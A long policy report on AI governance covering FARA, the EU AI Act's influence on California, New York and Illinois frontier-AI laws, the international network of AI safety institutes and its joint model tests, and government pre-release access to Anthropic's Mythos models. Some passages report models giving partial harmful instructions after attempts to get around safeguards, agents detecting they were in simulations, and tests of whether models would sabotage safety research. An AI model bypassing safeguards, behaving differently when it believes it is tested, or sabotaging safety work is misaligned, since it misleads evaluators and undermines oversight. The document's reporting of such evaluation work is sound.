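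Supporters reply that a registered agent may publish, lobby and demonstrate as much as before, while the audience learns who is behind the message. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, called transparency "key" to robust debate. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1987, when it let the government classify three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" under FARA, reasoning that the label did not stop anyone from showing them. In February 2026 a federal court in New York also rejected a claim that criminal enforcement of FARA chills protected speech (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). The defendant, former CIA analyst Sue Mi Terry, was accused of working for South Korea. The Justice Department later deferred the prosecution, according to Caplin & Drysdale.

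The reply is convincing for someone like Rivera, who could easily have handled the paperwork and had strong reasons to hide his client. It is less convincing for the volunteer in Ohio. She would have to file copies of her leaflets, keep records for three years and describe herself to her neighbours as working for a foreign principal, so she might stop leafleting. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that she knew she was breaking the law, but they could still investigate her. A public warning about criminal penalties can also frighten people who have no duty to register.

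On 5 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four activists, three of them from the Uhuru movement, a Black socialist group, for conspiring to act as Russian agents. They received probation and community service. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), published in The Militant, a socialist newspaper that opposes the ruling, notes that the jury had acquitted them of acting as unregistered agents. Prosecutors relied on section 951, although the newspaper treats this as a FARA case, and they had to prove an agreement to work under Russian direction. An opponent of data centres who has made no such agreement is in a different legal position, even if she repeats an argument that Chinese state media also use.

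Investigators can also learn a great deal about people they never charge. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months seeking wider powers for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about American citizens. Companies need to report threats against their buildings and staff. But if officials also treat opposition to data centres as a sign of foreign influence, companies and law enforcement could use the same powers to share information about peaceful critics.

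ICNL wants Congress to target FARA more precisely. One way would be to limit it to people who work for foreign governments and parties, or who take substantial foreign money for political work. The law would then still cover Rivera, as well as an American group that took Beijing's money to campaign against data centres. It would leave out most employees of a research centre like GovAI, unless the British government were paying for their political work. Neither the current law nor the narrower one would do much about the operators OpenAI caught, because FARA applies to agents inside the United States and those operators were probably in China. OpenAI stopped them by closing their accounts.

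## How European law reaches American companies and state legislatures

The EU can affect what American companies do, and even what American legislatures pass, without lobbying anyone in the United States. If OpenAI writes a risk assessment because the AI Act requires one and then relies on it everywhere, there is no foreign agent for FARA to cover. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports many of its rules this way, without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A Columbia Law School article about her work, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts this process with treaties and with coercion through sanctions.

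The effect can be de facto, when companies apply the European standard worldwide because separate versions would cost more, or de jure, when legislatures elsewhere copy the European text or its main ideas. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, produced both. California passed a similar law in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and more than a dozen states followed, according to the news site CalMatters. But the ideas changed as they spread. The German Marshall Fund found that many of those states had used a model from Virginia, which technology companies had influenced more heavily.

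### Bradford's conditions

Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto form:

1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules. If another country's rules were stricter, companies would build to those instead.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go to a country with looser rules.
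5. Companies gain more from keeping one version of a product or practice than from running a looser one elsewhere.

The AI Act meets the first and third conditions, since the EU has about 450 million residents and its law is stricter than any federal AI rules in the United States. The second is doubtful, because the AI Office has strong powers but few people to evaluate the most advanced models. The fourth mostly holds, because a laboratory can't escape the Act by training in Texas. But it can keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and then it has no reason to change anything to comply with the Act.

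### What a laboratory can split by region

The fifth condition is the hardest to judge for frontier models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, then head of policy at GovAI, examined it when the draft Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The paper describes "early forking", where a company changes a product so early in development that it must maintain two separate products from then on. Duties that apply earlier in development are therefore harder to confine to Europe.

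The AI Act's copyright rules, for example, require developers to respect copyright owners who opt out of having their work mined for data. If a laboratory leaves a newspaper's archive out of its training data for this reason, Americans also get a model that wasn't trained on the archive, unless the laboratory trains a second model at enormous cost. Similarly, protecting the European model requires securing its weights in California, because both markets use the same weights.

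Risk assessments are hard to split between the European and American markets for a different reason. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so anywhere, so when a company tests for this to comply with EU law, the results apply to American users too. Documentation is also easy to reuse, but Americans gain little from it if it goes only to the EU's AI Office.

Product features are much easier to vary by country. A company can switch off image generation or a voice mode for European accounts and leave it on elsewhere. GovAI's study of delayed releases shows that companies do hold products back. Filters added after training can also differ by country, although each extra set needs testing.

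On this reasoning, European law should make the models Americans use better tested and better protected more often than it changes their answers. That partly answers Vice President Vance's worry about speech, because if the AI Office ever demanded that a model refuse certain political questions, a company could probably comply with a filter for European users.

There is little direct evidence of the de facto effect. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes research finding that nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. The Act is clearly a reference point outside Europe, but mentioning it takes little effort, and a company may do so to reassure investors without changing how it tests its models.

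### Who signed the Code of Practice

Euronews reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories. The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer.

Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also reported that no Chinese company had signed. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

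*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code of practice. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused to sign and still sells in Europe. But Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company that dislikes the Code may still choose to sign.

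It is hard to show that signing the Code changed what these companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies for managing severe risks by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before the Code was ready. Meta published one in February 2025 and then declined to sign. The Code may have made companies more thorough, but the fuller documents it requires go to the AI Office, and companies have to publish summaries only in some cases. California has also required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026, so any improvement after that date could be due to California's law as much as to the Code.

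### Three state laws beside the AI Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first American law specifically about the safety of frontier models, on 29 September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some duties by another year.

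| | AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| **Safety plan** | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published |
| **Report on each new model** | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
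| **Outside checks** | Usually outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer states how far outsiders took part | As in California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| **Copyright and training data** | Copyright policy and public summary of data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

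In all three states, most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, developers must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also regularly send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whereas the AI Act concentrates on models that companies put on the market.

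California's SB 53 covers three of the four risks in the EU's Code. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The law omits the Code's fourth risk, harmful manipulation, which is the category that Americans worried about free speech have most reason to object to.

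CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state laws with the Code and with the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, and finds that they largely agree on methods, such as assessing and reducing risks, but differ on what they cover. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) goes further, describing the three state laws as a coordinated set that pulls American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. That description fits the duties on frontier models, but the state laws contain nothing like the Act's rules for hiring software or its list of banned practices. Their enforcement is also far weaker. A state cannot use these laws to order a model off the market, and a $1 million fine is a small fraction of the roughly $12 billion that Alphabet could theoretically face in Europe.

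### Where the state laws came from

The clearest borrowing is between American states. New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls New York's change of course an example of the "Sacramento Effect". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois then took many of its core duties from both states.

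The 10^26 threshold has an American source too, Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act's threshold is 10^25, so a legislature copying it would more likely have chosen that number.

The safety frameworks probably resemble European ones because both are based on the companies' own policies. SB 53 says that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, but that a law was needed because not all of them reported consistently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this almost word for word. The experts who wrote the EU's Code could read the same company policies, so some of the apparent European influence on California may have come from California in the first place.

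The Illinois audit has no obvious European model either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among the RAISE Act's terms before New York rewrote the law. CCIA, a technology industry lobby, objected that some legislators wanted to require audits, which would go beyond the AI Act because the Code can let companies assess themselves.

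California's definition of AI has more mixed origins. SB 53 defines a model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and the AI Act uses very similar words. EU officials discussed the definition with California legislators in 2024. But both texts closely follow a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States. Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired California's Senate Judiciary Committee, told CalMatters that the state's definition drew on federal agencies, the OECD and the EU.

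The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that February, referred openly to European law. The bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm under certain conditions. A developer with a similar safety plan could meet those conditions by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the version engrossed before final passage, only federal rules can substitute for the state's. California and New York have a similar clause for incident reports, and neither state lets a company submit its European paperwork instead.

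### Colorado's closer copy

Colorado is a better example of the Brussels effect. Its AI law of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, which are also a central concern of the AI Act. It required notices, documentation and impact assessments. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024) reports that a working group of legislators from several states had heard multiple presentations from EU officials. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, described the goal as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it".

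Even Colorado copied the AI Act only in part. Its law also used ideas from American agencies and, unlike the AI Act, did not cover police use of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on start-ups. Colorado has since narrowed the law, removing some of what it had taken from the EU. The GW Regulatory Studies Center attributes this change to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

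### The EU's office in San Francisco

The EU opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022. Daily Journal's *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024) describes it as a small office inside the Irish consulate. De Graaf, the EU's senior envoy for digital matters, had worked on the Digital Markets Act. His job was to promote European technology policy and build ties with Silicon Valley.

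The office did try to influence legislation. CalMatters reported that de Graaf and other EU officials made at least six trips to Sacramento in two months in spring 2024. De Graaf discussed three bills with the legislators who introduced them: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's on discrimination by automated systems, Buffy Wicks's on watermarking, and Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on the safety of large models. He estimated that the three bills would cover 70% to 80% of the AI Act. Miller writes that de Graaf was "advising" on them. De Graaf also told a public hearing that the EU wanted to set the global standard. *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco*, an episode of Euractiv's podcast The Tech Brief, describes the Commission's work with California legislators as "direct" and "intensive".

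Two of the three bills stalled in the legislature that year, and Newsom vetoed the third, SB 1047, in September. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a lighter bill that followed the principles of an expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. The California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources, but not the EU. Earlier conversations with de Graaf may still have shaped Wiener's thinking, but the reported meetings were mostly about the bills that failed.

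### Foreign influence or a legislature's choice

American critics were suspicious of the office early on. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Cruz told de Graaf that the office appeared to be a "regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil". However, Brussels makes the enforcement decisions, and the office's documented work in Sacramento was persuasion. R Street Institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* accuses EU officials of pressing companies to accept European mandates. It also notes that Wiener welcomed the office to San Francisco and later sponsored SB 1047. That sequence suggests European influence but doesn't prove it, because Wiener represented the city where many of these companies are based and could have become interested in AI without European prompting.

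The usual reply is that elected Americans chose these laws. The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act amendments by 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The Illinois bill had sponsors from both parties. The governors gave domestic reasons for signing. Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, and the Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blamed Congress and the president for failing to act.

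A vote does not rule out outside influence on legislators. They take ideas from companies, campaigners, other states and foreign governments, and their constituents have a fair interest in knowing which. De Graaf's contacts were unusually easy to discover because he testified in public and described his meetings to reporters. Legislators could ignore his advice without penalty, and voters can remove those who took it. The evidence of foreign influence on the three frontier laws is weak. Colorado's legislators learned from the EU and said so, but they decided what to keep.

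The reply works less well for the de facto effect, because no American legislator votes on it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that European rules spread "without democratic participation by those impacted". The paper is mainly about poorer countries, but an American whose chatbot changed because of a European copyright rule would have the same complaint.

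California's AI rules put residents of other states in a similar position. According to Dougherty (2026), legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a developer may well follow their rules nationwide. A voter in Texas had no say in those rules either, but she helps elect Congress, which could replace them. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would turn much of the three states' approach into federal law and override other state rules. Congress cannot replace or override the AI Act, so American companies would still have to follow it for the models they sell in Europe.

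## What happened to the international network of AI safety institutes

Governments can also influence one another's oversight of AI by agreeing on how to test models, which worried Senator Cruz. The obvious forum for such agreements is the Network, a group of ten government AI institutes that first met in November 2024. Its members have published three joint tests and one guidance document, none of them binding.

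### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of agreements between pairs of governments, including the memorandum that the United States and Britain signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum, under which the two institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. A developer that gives one institute access to a model can use a contract to forbid it from sharing what it finds.

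Seven weeks later, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to form an international network. The signatories might share information about models' risks, monitor safety incidents and write evaluations together, but they did not promise outright to do any of this. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members of the network. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the last of the ten initial members. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

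CSIS argued that membership served American interests. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, was about to draw up the Code of Practice for the largest models, almost all of which were American. If the office borrowed from the Network's work, as it might, American experts could influence European rules by helping to write the methods those rules would rely on.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common ways to test it, looking for shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and involving countries at all levels of development.

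Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The American share of $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year. Even under Biden, American officials presented the Network partly as a way to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

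### One model, three scores

Shortly before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a trial of testing methods. The testers knew that some of the benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model.

One benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but its first scores were 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limits they had set on answer length and the ways their software extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

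On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving their instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. Debugging could not remove this gap because it did not result from a mistake. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the other two are closer to what it does with basic instructions.

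Such gaps would matter a great deal if a law relied on test scores. Suppose a government banned the release of any model that scored above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill. With results like these, the model would have been banned under the American team's score but allowed under the other two teams' scores.

### Languages and agents

Singapore led the second exercise, whose report first appeared in June 2025. Nine members took part, but not the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others were meant to get around the model's safeguards. A separate AI model graded the answers, and people at each institute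 checked the grades in their own languages.

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to get around them. In several languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The members concluded that automatic grading still needed human checks, especially for mixed answers like these. They named the two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, but did not say which results came from which model, so a buyer cannot use the report to choose between them.

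The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led one of its two parts, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). This part used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. The stronger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. The low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

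Britain led the cybersecurity part, which produced the most useful evidence on comparability. AISI, the AI Office and Australia gave two open models the same sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. One model ran out of its text allowance on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the allowance barely helped. Making the answers more random lowered one model's performance but not the other's, and the choice of puzzles had the largest effect on the results.

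The number of attempts also mattered. On the easier set, each model solved about half of the puzzles only some of the time, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a given puzzle. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The first exercise had shown that institutes could get different scores by accident, and this one gave them a better idea of which settings they needed to agree on.

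The United States was again not a listed participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of the harder puzzles. The other members had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from checking answers to writing fraud tasks, but no document shows that it ran a model. It may therefore still depend on Singapore or Britain to repeat a test it helped design.

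### CAISI's new remit

On 3 June 2025, between the second and third reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in models from adversary countries.

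Its foreign role changed more. CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The Network thus included both an agency assigned to resist foreign regulation and the AI Office, which was preparing to enforce the AI Act against American companies.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvão, in *From Safety to Security*, argued that the new name "codifies governing intent", meaning speed and limited regulation, and feared a loss of accountability. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as keeping the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that had urged Congress to give the institute a basis in law and so had reason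 to stress continuity. CAISI's later testing agreements support MacKenzie's view of the domestic work, but its foreign remit makes Carvão's view more convincing on international cooperation.

The United States stayed in the Network. About six weeks after Lutnick's announcement, American representatives attended a meeting of its directors in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

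### Dropping "safety"

CAISI hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025. The members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change from a draft document. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed it the next day, attributing the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explains little, since faster development could equally justify more work on safety. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, but those in Singapore and Canada kept it.

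The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. Much of the agreement concerns ordinary good practice. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat, check the results for errors and state how uncertain they are. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

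The members and the companies they consulted had not settled the more fundamental questions of whether evaluators should use a "risk model" and how much they should publish. A risk model is an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. For example, a high score in chemistry shows that a model is good at chemistry, but it takes further argument to show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The concern about publishing was that details of a dangerous test could help an attacker.

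American officials described the same work in more national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits CAISI with founding the Network, which Biden's officials launched seven months before CAISI had that name.

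### The guidance of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary CAISI draft that was open for comment until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

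The guidance covers tests that software can grade. An evaluator first defines exactly which ability to measure, then chooses a benchmark that is neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. The evaluator then settles the procedure, tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs the test and looks for errors.

Its advice on comparability addresses the problem that the three institutes ran into in 2024. It advises evaluators to always grade answers by the same criteria, but to decide whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. By this standard, the American team could improve its prompts for the reading test, provided it recorded what it changed and why.

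The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or how to interpret results. These are among the things an official would most want to know about before the release of a dangerous model. The members say they may cover some of them later, and they plan to cover agents next.

Individual institutes have proposed answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as data on biological or nuclear weapons. France's institute recommends starting with cheap tests and going further only where the results could change a decision.

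A footnote in the guidance cites the requirement in the EU's Code of Practice that evaluations be valid and reproducible. An evaluator hired by a company to satisfy the Code could therefore follow a method that began as an American draft. This is the kind of American influence on Europe that CSIS hoped for in 2024, and the opposite of the European influence on America that Cruz feared. It is still uncertain whether the AI Office will accept such evaluations.

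### What the members gave up

The members' statements since San Diego differ from the 2024 mission in several ways:

| | Mission of November 2024 | Aims since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Understand the risks of advanced AI, suggest solutions and reduce harm | Improve the measurement of advanced AI, so that people can trust and adopt it |
| **Interpreting results** | A priority for shared guidance | Outside the scope of the first guidance |
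| **Other countries** | Actively involve all regions and share tools with them | Test across languages and cultures, with no similar pledge on involvement |
| **Main audience** | Governments and society | Outside evaluators, and the governments and businesses that use their work |
| **Leadership** | United States as chair | Britain as coordinator |

The network kept the same members and continued to seek common testing methods. Its 2024 mission already mentioned trust and innovation, but alongside an explicit aim of reducing harm, which is the clearest loss. The main addition is practical advice for evaluators outside government.

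The members have not publicly said who proposed the new name. They may have given up "safety" to keep the United States in the group. After Vance's Paris speech and Kratsios's remarks at the UN, CAISI could more easily defend a group devoted to measurement than one devoted to safety. The month after the name changed, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, but CAISI stayed in the Network. However, American representatives had gone to Vancouver while the group still used its old name, so the word alone had not kept them away. Staying in the group has not restored the Americans' earlier role in joint testing, because the members have published no joint test since July 2025.

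The Network's members published three exercises in about eight months and then none in the next sixteen. This gap is better evidence than the new name for the harsher view that the change emptied the Network of its purpose. The members' guidance also avoids some of the tests most relevant to serious harm. But the Network had less of a safety role to lose than its first name suggested. Its first exercise used school maths problems, its mission statement qualified most of its plans with "as appropriate", and it had no record of removing a specific danger from a specific model.

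A more favourable view is that measurement is suitable work for technical bodies whose governments disagree about regulation. CAISI and the AI Office are unlikely to agree on how much risk a company may take, but both benefit if a score of 96% means the same in Washington as in Brussels. Countries with different building codes can likewise agree on how to measure the strength of steel. However, choosing what to measure is partly a political decision. According to the guidance, automatic grading can also lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

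This last view best explains what the members do, and it already applied to their first test in 2024. American politics probably explains much of the wording and timing. The critics are right that the members lowered their ambitions, particularly on interpreting results, but the members would still have struggled to agree on what counts as safe if the network had kept "safety" in its name.

### No power over developers

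The Network has had no legal powers under either name. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model, fix a flaw or delay a release, and it cannot make one member share its findings with another. Six of the seven main models in the joint tests had openly available weights, so the testers did not need special access from the developers of those six.

Individual members can do more than the network as a whole. The AI Office can demand access under the AI Act, but only to enforce EU law, so it cannot use that power on behalf of other members such as Japan or Kenya. In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The ten members have not done this as a group.

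China, which produces the strongest open models, is not a member of the network. Britain coordinates the network, but that role gives it no special right of access to American models, and in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new ones from AISI.

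## Who may test American models before release

The Network's members can agree on how to test a model, but a government can test one before its release only if the developer provides it. In 2026, governments also needed the US government to tolerate this. Most of the disputes concerned Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic released four versions between April and November, and British and European officials had different access to each.

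### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in a defensive cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. The partners, most of them American companies, could use the model to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI also tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. AISI published both sets of results itself, so its access is well documented.

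According to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but it still had no access to the model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer European authorities its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic might want to work only with the best outside testers and to keep bureaucracy and the risk of leaks low. He said the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a track record. But Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been free to choose.

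Europeans disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, worried about banks that still run on ageing software. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already finding and fixing flaws with weaker models. He expected a few difficult years but no "doomsday", according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

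### The export directive of June

In early June Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 9 June the company had launched a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the restricted release as a collaboration with the US government.

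Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter and gives two reasons for the order: concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit.

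American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order covered employees. Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. The order's wording also covered AISI's British staff.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said it could give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on foreign access to Mythos 5. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, while ENISA waited until September.

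The June dispute is the best documented of these because a named official signed a dated letter and Anthropic announced its response. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners that month, reportedly at the government's request.

At the G7 summit in France, governments also tried to negotiate a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. RUSI found that the meeting between European leaders, Trump and the AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

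### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

British access seemed to have recovered by late July. According to *It was in the system card*, a post on a personal blog, Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 5 for cyber testing and published the findings in the system card, the safety report released with the model.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the second of which AISI had not tested. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, which first reported the story, said that comparable American organisations did get access.

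The evidence that Britain lacks access to Mythos 5.1 comes from named as well as unnamed sources. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it, Stan reports. The reason is less certain. Anthropic did not give one publicly, though it wrote that it was working with the US government to add international partners.

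At about the same time, ENISA began testing Mythos 5, three months after that model's launch. It did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

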